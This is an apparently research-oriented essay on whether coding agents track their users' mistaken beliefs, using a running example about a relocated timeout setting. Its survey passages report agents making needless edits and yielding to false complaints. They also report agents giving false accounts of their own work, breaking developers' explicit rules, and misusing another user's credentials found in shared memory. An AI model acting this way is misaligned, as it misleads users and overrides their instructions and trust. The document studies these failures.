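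On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45% on the belief questions but succeeded in only 3% to 8% of their attempts. No model completed any hard task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues inspected 40 failures and attributed 37 to how the agents handled information. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. In another, the agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Trouble with moving objects is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had discarded any task that agents failed even when they all had full information.

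The gap is smaller than it looks. A model that completes 8% of its attempts will rarely succeed three times in a row, so the zeros add little information beyond the low averages. The researchers also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed, which selects for tasks where models act wrongly. On the standard tasks, which they selected a little less harshly, Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts but scored only 27.5% on the belief questions. Gemini Pro also did better at acting than at reporting. These results support the view that a model can be better at one ability than the other, but they don't show that models generally have more information about others than they use. The tasks also mostly depend on what a teammate doesn't know, whereas Mia believes something false.

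### Three possible causes

Suppose an agent correctly tells a researcher that Mia would look in config.py, but then, in an ordinary session, edits config.py for her without mentioning the move. This could have at least three causes.

The agent may be unable to infer what Mia believes from a git record and a one-line request, even if it can do so from a story that mentions she was away. It may have the ability but not use it, because nothing in her request requires thinking about her. Or it may have represented her mistake while editing, but the representation didn't affect the edit, perhaps because the agent was obeying her wording.

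Asking the agent about Mia's belief can't show whether it had already represented that belief but didn't act on it, or could have represented it but didn't, because the question itself prompts the agent to represent it. A researcher would have to examine the agent's activations during a run in which nobody asks about her belief.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did this for what users want, though not for what they believe. In the experiment, users tell a small language model about something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some say they are proud of it and want recognition, while others ask for blunt criticism, but every message ends with the same text. Kwon trained a probe on the model's activations just before it replied, then tested the probe on phrasings it had not been trained on. The probe identified what the user wanted every time in all six models, while a classifier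 that used only the words of the message did no better than chance.

Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. When the user wanted recognition, these three left out unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Steering the first three models' activations in a direction related to the user's intent raised their rate to between 85% and 98%.

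The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time when users only implied what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. A classifier that used only the words was right 65% of the time.

This is good evidence that a model can represent something about its user and not act on it. But in the model that Kwon studied most closely, an explicit instruction worked as well as steering, so the model was able to act on the representation and didn't do so by default. In practice, then, it may be hard to distinguish a representation that has no effect on action from an ability that nothing has prompted the model to use. The steering was also rather crude, since at full strength it could override a user's explicit request for criticism. Beliefs may be harder for a model to act on than wants, because acting on Mia's mistake means departing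 from what she wrote.

### Bug reports about working code

The nearest thing to a false-belief test for coding agents is FixedBench, from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 tasks are based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a report of a bug that has already been fixed in the code, so anyone who sent the report would wrongly believe that the program was still broken.

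The right response is to leave the program alone, though agents may still add tests or change comments and documentation. In the main version, the fix is the most recent change in the git history, and the agent can run the project's tests straight away. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models, each in its maker's own coding agent, and the agents made needless changes to the program in 35% to 65% of cases.

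The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each left the working code alone.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

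Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first did not help, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both models improved considerably only when told what to do if the bug was gone. More reasoning had little effect. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to label what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. The labels are approximate, since about a fifth of those they checked by hand were wrong. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Claude acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone. When the instruction also allowed it to report this and stop, the figure was 81.0%. Claude therefore noticed that the bug was gone about equally often under both instructions, but it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often when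 it had explicit permission to do so.

This looks like Kwon's result in a coding agent. Claude often had the relevant fact but edited the program anyway. In most of the runs with needless edits, it fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, as if a bug report meant that something had to change. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because nearly all training tasks require a change. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) similarly points out that benchmarks mostly reward agents for resolving issues and seldom for stopping when there is nothing left to do.

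Some of the failures come from not checking. Claude had looked at the git history in 64% of the runs where it left the code alone, and in 31% of the runs where it made needless edits. When the researchers removed the history and left Claude to set up the project itself, its success rate fell from 65% to 50%.

### Bugs that are only partly fixed

An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on FixedBench. The researchers therefore also used 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried to fix the bug and failed, so the program still needed a change. With only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. The instruction that had worked well on the fixed bugs raised these rates to 81.3% and 93.6%.

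Both models therefore left the code alone more often when the bug was still there than when it was gone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because another model had failed the 150 tasks, so they are probably harder than average. Still, it suggests that the models made many of their correct decisions in the main test without establishing that the program worked. An agent that saw a recent attempt at a fix and assumed it had succeeded would produce much the same results.

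### Why FixedBench doesn't test belief attribution

In FixedBench, unlike in the Sally-Anne test, the right action depends on the facts rather than on someone's belief, so an agent can pass by running the program, seeing that the bug doesn't occur, and stopping. It doesn't need to consider that someone wrote the bug report, let alone what that person believed.

An agent can also fail FixedBench even if it represents the reporter's mistake correctly, because it takes the report as an order to change something. Gloaguen and colleagues call this "task-level sycophancy", meaning that the agent accepts the premise of a bug report without questioning it. Since an agent can pass just by checking the code and fail just by obeying the report, we can't tell from either result whether it has a user model.

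FixedBench also lacks a true-belief control in which the code stays the same and only the user's belief changes. The tasks with unfixed and partly fixed bugs change the code itself, so an agent that looks only at the code will notice the difference. The benchmark does measure whether an agent notices that a request rests on a false premise and lets this affect what it does, an ability the agent needs before it can help Mia.

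### Users who are wrong in the middle of a task

The models in FixedBench are now several generations old. Some later studies have tested newer models with a mistaken user who takes part in the session.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user edit the code while the agent worked on it. The edits were small and looked plausible, but they conflicted with the task. The researchers checked that an otherwise correct solution would fail if the user's edit remained. The agent received a message that the user had made the change.

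Across nine models, these edits lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The strongest models were barely affected. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder fell by 16.5 points. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code remained at the end.

The best agents can therefore override a user who is wrong about the code, at least when the task description and the tests contradict the user. This is evidence against the idea that agents always obey the user. It doesn't show that these agents considered what the user believed, because an agent that treated the edit as one more bug would do just as well. In Mia's case the agent has less to go on, since she has supplied no description that contradicts her request.

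Mistaken complaints seem to have a stronger effect. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited the source code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Rules telling agents to stand firm had the same drawback as the best instruction in FixedBench. One model given such rules left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of the valid bug reports that arrived while its work was unfinished.

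A better method was to have the agent record its claims about each requirement before replying to the user. This cut needless edits to between 23% and 50%, and the agent still attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports. The method works by making the agent keep track of what it has established about the code. The agent doesn't record what the user believes, so agents can handle mistaken users much better without attributing beliefs to them.

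These results also don't show whether the agents that gave in believed the complaint. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after a false accusation. It cites evidence that a model can register a user's claim as false and still agree with it.

### Users who say what they believe

An agent shouldn't have to infer a belief that the user states. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

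The models were right 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "James believes that p", they were right about 80.7% of the time. The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%, even though it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

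These models are old, and the leading ones of late 2026 may well get such questions right. But the difference between "I" and "James" matters when applying false-belief tests to coding agents, because Sally is always a third person, while Mia is the one writing to the agent. A model could do well on stories about Sally and still misjudge what its own user believes.

The errors are reality-based answers, but they may not come from an inability to represent beliefs. Assistants learn to correct people who get facts wrong, and a model that reads "I believe that p" may treat p as a claim to check. If Mia wrote that she believed the timeout was in config.py and asked whether she believed it, a model with this habit might reply, "No, it's in settings.toml." The model would answer her question wrongly but still give her the information she needs, without using her belief to decide what to do.

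### Complaints in real sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often this matters in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects, using a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Two human annotators judged 93% of a sample of these episodes to be genuine.

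The most common problem, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit rule from the developer. It misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%, misreported its own work in 22.6%, and misdiagnosed the project in 11.6%. (An episode could have more than one problem.) In many cases of misread intent, the developer had left out something important. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

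None of the categories covers a developer who was wrong about the code, but such cases may not be rare. The study counts a problem only if the developer objects, and a mistaken developer whose agent does as it is told has no reason to object. Mia would read that her timeout was now 60 seconds and carry on. If she came back later to complain that the program still timed out, the study would probably record a false claim of success by the agent, and her mistake would not appear in the data. The sessions are therefore weakest as evidence about how agents respond to a user's mistaken belief.

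They do show that agents are far from fully obedient, since broken rules are the largest category of problem and their share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems became less frequent overall. Developers may be especially likely to object when an agent breaks a rule, so this share is weak evidence of how often agents obey. But a researcher who sees a literal edit can't assume that the agent was just following instructions.

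Agents also cause some of their users' false beliefs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and assured the user that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user believed this until they restarted the server and got the same errors. To model its user well, an agent would need to remember what it had told the user as well as what the user had seen.

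### Misreading the code

An agent can't recognise that Mia is wrong about the code if it is wrong about the code itself. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents are wrong about code in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*. They ran four open-weight models on 100 programming tasks and extracted 76,537 claims from the models' written reasoning. Another agent then checked each claim against the task description, the original code and the documentation.

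Claims about what the task required were wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% for claims about what a proposed fix would achieve. Newer models solved more tasks than older ones but made more faulty claims in total, because their reasoning was longer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents understand the task better than the code, but this doesn't show that agents model their users' beliefs well. The task descriptions in the study set out the required behaviour in detail, and the researchers treated them as authoritative. Understanding a correct description is a different skill from noticing that a description is wrong. The researchers also sorted claims into types that concern only the code, the requirements and the fix. A claim such as "the user seems to think this file is still in use" doesn't fit any of these types, so we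 can't tell from the study whether the models had such thoughts.

Most faulty claims did no harm, and nearly all successful runs contained some. But the researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect solutions to at least one faulty claim. When they replayed a run and corrected the claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time, so these agents could usually act on the right information once they had it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, similarly found that false premises were the most common trigger of decisive errors, accounting for 30.7% of them.

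One of the faulty claims closely resembles Mia's mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2 added a check to one part of a program's configuration and reasoned that the program would run it on loading, but the program ran such checks only on the top-level sections, so it never used the new one. A model that can make this error could also share Mia's false belief that the program still reads config.py, and edit the wrong file for that reason.

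Experimenters ask children where the marble is now to check that they know its real location. A test of a coding agent needs a similar reality question, such as which file the program loads the timeout from. If the agent answers incorrectly, a researcher can't count its edit to config.py as a failure to take Mia's belief into account.

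## Whether an agent keeps a model of its user between sessions

Mia's one-line request is weak evidence of what she believes, but earlier sessions may contain better evidence. Suppose she and the agent changed the timeout in config.py together last month, and she hasn't touched the setting since. An agent that still had this information would have good reason to suspect that she doesn't know about Omar's move. But the information is lost when that session ends unless the model or its scaffold stores it.

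### What counts as persistence

A user model persists if information about this user, formed earlier, changes what the agent does later when the present instruction is the same. Let c be the context of the present session, and m whatever the agent has kept about the user from before. The user model persists if different records lead the agent's policy π to different actions a:

π(a | c, m₁) ≠ π(a | c, m₂)

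For example, m₁ might come from sessions in which Mia edited config.py, and m₂ from sessions in which she approved Omar's change.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which preserves information across interactions, from a user model, which brings information about the user into a decision. By this definition, a user model can have any format, and an agent can store information about its user without having one. For example, the agent may never retrieve a stored preference, or may retrieve it and then act as it would have without it.

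*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests coding agents' memory in a way that fits this definition. It runs the same agent on the same task with the same tools and budget, changes only the memory, and uses the project's tests to check whether the work improves. Asking the agent to recall an earlier session wouldn't show whether memory improves its work, just as asking where Mia will look doesn't show what the agent will do for her.

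The information also has to be about the user. A note that the program reads the timeout from settings.toml would persist and change the agent's edits, but it would be just as useful to an agent working for Omar.

### Context, files and weights

Within a session, the agent needs almost no extra machinery to retain what its user has said, because the conversation stays in its context. If Mia mentions at the start that she has been away for a month, the remark can still affect an edit two hours later. It may disappear if the scaffold has to summarise a long conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file after such a summary, but this does not restore a remark that Mia made only in conversation.

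Agents that keep any information between sessions mostly rely on stored files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found five with no persistent memory. It doesn't count user-written instruction files as memory, because the agent never updates them. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), coding agents lose track of a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) partly blames developers for building and testing these agents on isolated tasks, where learning about a user isn't rewarded. Longer studies suggest that learning about users would help. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents that remembered a user's preferences gained a growing lead in user satisfaction over 20 sessions.

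A model's weights are normally the same for everyone, but a developer can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on one user's data. *User as Engram* (2026) reports that writing a user's facts into an adapter also affects unrelated text. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), adapters captured a user's style well but confidently made up facts that were missing from the user's history. A model with an adapter trained on Mia's sessions might therefore write comments like hers and still be wrong about where she thinks the timeout is.

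Training can also make a model better at understanding users in general without storing anything about a particular one. In *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model simulated users whose goals and beliefs changed during a conversation. An assistant with access to those mental states wrote the replies, and the researchers trained smaller models on the replies without showing them the states. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13 percentage points on belief questions from BigToM, a theory-of-mind benchmark, but OLMo-3-7B's score fell. Even the improved model would have no information about Mia until she wrote to it.

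A model's ordinary weights contain information about a few well-known people. Claude Code puts the user's e-mail address in the context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence about its own behaviour. Mia is probably not famous enough for this to matter.

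### A second agent that studies the user

In ToM-SWE, a second agent models the user so that the coding agent can concentrate on the code. It keeps three layers of memory:

- the full record of every past session
- an analysis of each session, covering what the user was trying to do, how they communicated and what they preferred
- an overall profile that combines the analyses

During a session, the coding agent can call the second agent as a tool, sending it a question and the conversation so far. The second agent has the overall profile in its context and can search the older records or open particular files, with a default limit of three such steps. It returns suggestions, which become part of the coding agent's context. When the session ends, the second agent analyses the new conversation and updates the profile. OpenHands, the platform on which the researchers built the system, now offers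 it to developers and stores each profile in a file called user_model.json.

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues collected 453 real coding sessions and derived their 15 developer profiles from them. Each profile came with a history of 20 sessions from one developer, in which GPT-5 had reworded the developer's messages to fit the profile. They then took 500 real software issues from an existing benchmark. GPT-5 played the user, turning each issue into a casual request and answering the agent's questions in character. An issue counted as solved if the agent's code passed the issue's original tests.

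The success rates of 59.7% with the second agent and 18.1% without it come from the version that Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The preprint's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, which makes little difference to the argument.

### Where the improvement comes from

A coding agent benefits much less from searching old sessions itself than from working with a separate agent that models the user. With every model tested, the agent that searched solved fewer tasks than the pair, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet its success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4%. A single agent that handled both the code and the user modelling solved only about 27% of the 100 tasks in a trial. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to turn past conversations into definite statements about the user, because the raw text can distract it.

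This comparison slightly favors the second agent, which always ran on Claude Sonnet 4, even when the coding agent ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the gain could have come from the better model. But with the small model GPT-5 nano as the second agent, the pair still solved 38% of a sample of 100 tasks, at an extra cost of about two cents per session.

Some of the improvement also doesn't depend on keeping a user model between sessions. On an earlier benchmark of vaguely worded issues, which doesn't test memory of past sessions, adding the second agent raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%. Using another model to work out what the user wants seems to help by itself.

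It is less obvious how stored preferences could help an agent pass the tests for a software issue. Many of them concern things like branch names and commit messages, which don't affect whether a bug is fixed. The profiles probably help the agent ask questions. The simulated users have the full description of the issue, but some answer only the first of several questions, and some refuse to answer any once work has started. An agent that expects this can ask its most important question first, before it starts work. If this explanation is right, the benchmark rewards knowing how to get information from a user, which is a social skill but doesn't require noticing that the user is wrong.

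Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% as they were and another 12.1% after changes, which gives the 86% in the paper's abstract. The study had no control group, and nearly any developer might accept a suggestion like "keep your code edit minimal", which was one of the examples. The study is decent evidence that developers like such suggestions, but it only weakly supports the idea that the suggestions depended on an accurate picture of each developer.

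### What the stored profiles contain

The sample profile in the ToM-SWE paper describes a senior backend developer who prefers TypeScript and concise messages and wants questions at the start. It lists two coding preferences, "Always add type annotations" and "Write tests first", and summarises two past sessions in a few words each. It has no field for the developer's beliefs about the code, true or false.

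The system could still help with Mia's request. The bottom layer holds her past sessions in full, so a search for "timeout" would find the one in which she changed config.py. The second agent could compare that session's date with the date of Omar's change and suggest that Mia may not know about the move. But the benchmark gives its simulated users preferences for the agent to discover and no false beliefs about the code, so the results don't show whether an agent can keep track of a user's mistaken belief.

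Claude Code's automatic notes have a similar gap. According to Anthropic, they can record the user's role, expertise and working preferences, but leave out anything the agent can work out from the code, such as file paths. Leaving out such facts about the project makes sense, since a note about where the timeout is could become outdated. But the agent can't work out from the code where Mia *thinks* the timeout is, so if it treats her belief like a file path, it won't save it.

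Some research describes an agent's memory in terms of beliefs. In *HabitusMem* (2026), the memory consists of claims about the user that the agent revises as it learns more. If a user keeps rejecting one brand of wine and then asks for a bottle without naming a brand, the agent can act on a claim about the user's taste instead of searching old orders. *STALE* (2026) defines a belief as the assistant's best understanding of some attribute of the user, such as how they travel to work. Both papers describe the agent's beliefs about the user, whereas a false-belief test concerns the agent's beliefs about what the user believes, which are more complicated.

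*STALE* does raise a problem that applies to both. A user's situation can change without the user mentioning it, which makes the stored record wrong. Suppose the agent saves the note "Mia thinks the timeout is in config.py", and the next day she reads Omar's commit on her phone. Like Sally, the agent has missed a change and will act on an outdated belief, in this case a belief about Mia. Claude Code stores when the agent wrote each note, which shows how old the information is but not what Mia has read since.

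### User models in the activations

A model can also represent its user without any file. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in three small models with seven or eight billion weights each. Their method reads a compact description of the user from the model's activations and can write a changed version back into them.

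They first had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income was low, middle or high. The answers show what the model takes the user to be like, whether or not it is right. A second copy of the model got the same questions but never saw the conversation. All it had to go on was a list of 128 numbers, v, which the method computed from the first copy's activations, h, and added to the second copy's activations, s:

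v = A h

s′ = s + B v

The method trains the two matrices A and B so that the second copy's answers match the first copy's as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. The second copy receives no other information about the conversation, so whatever it gets right about the user must have come through those 128 numbers.

A probe could read the user's attributes from v almost as well as from the full activations, which are 32 times as large. Changing v also changed the model's answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing v toward a different value of an attribute changed 78% of the answers, compared with 21% for a similar push to the full activations and 13% for a random push. These changes were not very precise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

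The effects went beyond multiple-choice questions. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's inference about a user's income from middle to low, it recommended cheaper options for the same travel request. Changing what the model inferred about the user could also affect which requests it refused. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence. It identifies a small set of attention heads that carry a user's preferences and shows that intervening on them makes the output fit the user better.

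These results count against the view that a language model responds only to the wording of a request. They also nearly meet the definition of persistence, since information from one conversation changed the answers in a run that didn't include that conversation. But the researchers had to carry the information across themselves. They leave it to future work to test whether v could serve as a lasting memory that someone could inspect and edit.

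Much of v was the same for everyone. The three models started from a default user who was male, European and middle-income, and represented individual users as only slightly different. A coding agent may also have a default developer, who presumably knows where the settings are. If so, a one-line request might not be enough to make the agent consider that Mia doesn't know.

Earlier researchers often studied user models by putting an explicit statement about the user into the prompt. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on such statements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models had inferred from natural conversations. So a researcher who tests a coding agent by telling it that Mia thinks the timeout is in config.py may be studying a different representation from the one, if any, that the agent forms by working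 with her.

The study also doesn't show that models represent what users believe about the world. Its 13 attributes include gender, education, emotional state and trust in AI, but none is a claim the user believes. To test for that, researchers would have to extend the method to claims like "the timeout is in config.py" and include cases where the user's belief differs from the model's.

### A user model or just more instructions?

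The file could be read as only a set of instructions, with any real user model in the activations. Claude Code delivers its main instruction file to the model as a user message, so the line "Write tests first" reaches the model much as it would if Mia had typed it that morning. The agent can follow it without considering who she is. One developer in the ToM-SWE field study liked the system because it helped to "explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations".

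If the file is a model of Mia, it should work better for her than another developer's file. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) makes this comparison using real sessions from 13 developers. A language model wrote a file of guidance from each developer's past sessions, and the researchers replayed other sessions with a simulated developer. Another model graded the agent's work out of 100.

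| File given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own | 67.64 |
| A random other developer's | 67.75 |
| One file based on all the developers | 68.38 |

A stranger's file worked as well as the developer's own. Only the shared file did significantly better than no file, and it worked equally well when the researchers left out the developer's own sessions. Two annotators each found that about 87% of the claims in a sample of the personal files had at least some support in the developer's sessions, so those files weren't simply inaccurate. Most of the benefit seems to have come from advice that would help an agent working for anyone.

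The exception was tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions, where the agent scored 8.92 points higher with the developer's own file than with a stranger's and 5.67 points higher than with the shared one. This result rests on only 12 tasks, but it makes sense that a file becomes more useful when the developer has done similar work with the agent many times. The scores measure how well the agent completed the task, so they could miss other benefits to the developer, such as not having to repeat herself. However, the simulated developers asked for further changes slightly more often with their own file than with none.

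One reason to call the file a user model is that text can carry information about a person, as when a new colleague learns about Mia from a handover note. Another is that some entries describe the user instead of giving instructions. The agent has to work out what follows from "Senior backend developer", for example, such as leaving the basics out of an explanation.

The note "Mia thinks the timeout is in config.py" is even less like an instruction. If Mia asks for a longer timeout, the agent should change settings.toml and tell her about the move. If she asks it to delete settings.toml, it should warn her that the program needs the file. If Omar asks for either, the note is irrelevant. An agent that responded appropriately in all these cases would be using the note as information about Mia, and it would be odd to deny that it had a user model just because part of that model was in a text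 file.

Even a list of preferences counts as a user model if it changes what the agent does for that user. This is a weak standard, and a file that works equally well for a stranger barely meets it. A more useful test is whether the agent treats its notes as being about one person, so that a note about Mia affects its work for her but not for Omar.

Even then, a stored belief makes a false-belief test easier to pass. If the agent wrote the note about Mia after last month's session, it already did the harder task of inferring her belief from her actions. To predict today that she will open config.py, it may only need to read the note.

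## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Published tests already contain most of the controls needed to find out whether a coding agent models its user's beliefs. The experiment described here combines them, using the example of Mia and the timeout. It is an illustration that nobody has run, and its results are invented.

### The closest published test

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, used a language model to write 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief, 100 of them about software. In one example, a program stops because it can't find a package, and the user asks the agent to reinstall the package. It is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is running in, so reinstalling it won't help.

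Ruan and colleagues scored models on what they inferred about the user's belief and on the solution they proposed. On the software cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3 for beliefs and 24.0 for solutions when it handled the two in separate conversations. Its solution score rose to 39.3 when it was prompted to work out the user's beliefs and background and then use them. With a general instruction to reason step by step, the solution score was only 28.4, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

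Every user in the test is mistaken, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes mistaken users from correct ones. A model that routinely doubted its users would do well. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the beliefs and background of a user from a different case, the solutions got worse. This kind of control is useful, but a belief from another case is also misleading information about the problem, so it could hurt a model that considered only the code. The solutions were also written proposals graded by another model, not edits to a working program.

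### Taking the file name out of the request

Mia's original request named config.py, which reveals where she thinks the timeout is. The wording of other tests also reveals what the user believes. *MIRAGE-Bench* deliberately puts a plausible but wrong explanation of the bug into the instruction, and the user in Ruan's example asks for a reinstallation. These tests can fairly measure whether an agent checks what it is told, but they don't require it to infer an unstated belief.

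Suppose Mia instead writes, "Please raise the timeout to 60 seconds. I'll adjust it myself after tonight's test." Her message implies that she will soon open a file, but doesn't specify which one. The agent has a reason to consider which file she will open, because her adjustment will do nothing if the program no longer reads that file. Her message is the same in every version of the test, so it can't explain any difference in results between versions.

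The agent has to open the git history and a saved discussion of Omar's change to find evidence of what she knows. The project also has a third file, limits.toml, which contains other settings but has never held the timeout. Like the third hiding place in tests for children, this file makes it harder to succeed by guessing.

The 200 tasks would use different projects, people and settings. Each file name would appear equally often, and the files would swap roles in half the tasks, so that an agent couldn't succeed by always choosing config.py. An automatic check would confirm that changing the new file has an effect and changing the old one doesn't. Tan and colleagues used a similar check to confirm that their simulated users' edits conflicted with the task.

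### Four histories

People who see a change usually have true beliefs about it, and people who miss it often have false ones. To separate what Mia saw from what she believes, the experiment would use four histories:

- Mia is away when Omar moves the timeout to settings.toml, and nobody tells her. She thinks it is still in config.py.
- Mia approves the move and writes her request straight afterwards. She knows that the timeout is in settings.toml.
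- Mia is away during the move but later reads the change log and replies to Omar's entry. She then goes offline until the next day. She knows where the timeout is, although she never saw it move.
- Mia approves the move, but Omar later tells her that he has moved the timeout again, to limits.toml. He had planned to but never did. She thinks it is in limits.toml.

*CogToM* (2026), a theory-of-mind benchmark for language models, defines a false belief about location by whether the person witnessed a change and whether they were informed of it. In the change-log history, Mia did not witness the change but was informed of it, so an agent that only checks whether she was there will wrongly expect her to be mistaken.

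The history with Omar's false message adapts a case that Sahin and colleagues suggested, using a file that has never held the timeout.

### A README in Mia's place

In a parallel set of tasks, Mia knows where the timeout is, but the project's README, a document that introduces the project to readers, may be out of date. The README goes through the same four histories: its maintainers never update it, update it when the timeout moves, correct it later from the change log, or correct it and then mistakenly change the location it gives to limits.toml. Like the photograph in the false-photograph task, the README can be out of date but has no beliefs.

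Mehtiyev and colleagues have shown that this kind of comparison works with coding agents. Over 732 runs, they left one line of a project's instructions outdated, corrected it or removed it, and kept the code and task the same. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when the instructions gave an outdated test command, and in none when the command was corrected.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) put its outdated lines in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Such files would be a poor match for Mia's belief because an agent might follow them out of obedience. According to the paper, Claude Code's prompt includes the statement that the instructions in CLAUDE.md "OVERRIDE any default behavior", and Codex also labels its equivalent as instructions. An ordinary README would be a closer match because it reaches the model only when the agent opens it, as does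 the discussion that shows what Mia knows.

The agent should also come across both kinds of mistake at the same stage of its work. In Mehtiyev's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when it usually came across the problem while checking its fix, but in none of 20 runs when it came across the problem earlier. The effect of timing could therefore be mistaken for a difference between people and documents.

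### Sessions and memory

Researchers would test whether the agent keeps a user model by moving the evidence about Mia out of the project and into an earlier conversation. In the false-belief version, she and the agent change the timeout in config.py, and Omar later moves the timeout. In the true-belief version, she also tells the agent that she has read about Omar's change.

She then makes her request in the same session or in a new one. In a new session, the agent has its notes on the earlier conversation, no notes, or notes on another user, Priya. The notes record only events, because if they recorded beliefs, the agent could copy the answer from them. In a new session without notes, the agent can't tell the two versions apart, so if it responded to them differently, the materials would be flawed.

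Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, swapped users' memories in this way with several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. On new tasks, agents with the wrong user's memories passed about as many tests as before, but they followed only 21% to 33% of the user's preferences about documents, compared with 76% to 95% with the right memories. What the agents had learned about the work helped them with any user, but what they had learned about a user's preferences helped mainly with that user. Nobody was mistaken about the code in these tasks, so the study doesn't show whether what agents learn about a user's beliefs also helps mainly with that user.

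Priya's notes would have to be about the same timeout, or the agent might ignore them as irrelevant. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a character, separately varies whose memories a model receives and whether those memories suit the situation. All 16 models did better with the right character's memories of other situations than with another character's memories of the relevant situation.

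Whether the notes name Priya also matters. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could find another user's login details in a shared memory. The agents misused them in 92 of 305 runs when the memory did not name the owner, and in one of 305 when it did. Researchers would therefore test Mia's agent with notes that name Priya and notes that refer to her only as "the user". The agent should reasonably take the unnamed notes to be about Mia, so its response will show whether it uses them. Notes that name Priya shouldn't affect what it expects of Mia.

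A swap like this can show that stored notes cause a particular behaviour. In 50 cases, *PersistBench* (2026) replaced the user's stored memories with those from other cases but left the question unchanged. Failures such as telling users what they wanted to hear became much less common, so the original memories had caused many of them.

### Permission not to edit

An agent might notice a mistake but say nothing because it is obeying the user's request. To test this, one pair of conditions would add an instruction that the agent may report back instead of editing. A similar instruction helped agents leave working code alone in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues. If obedience is the problem, the agent should warn Mia more often when she is wrong, but only slightly more often when she is right. If warnings increase equally in both cases, the instruction has only made the agent more cautious.

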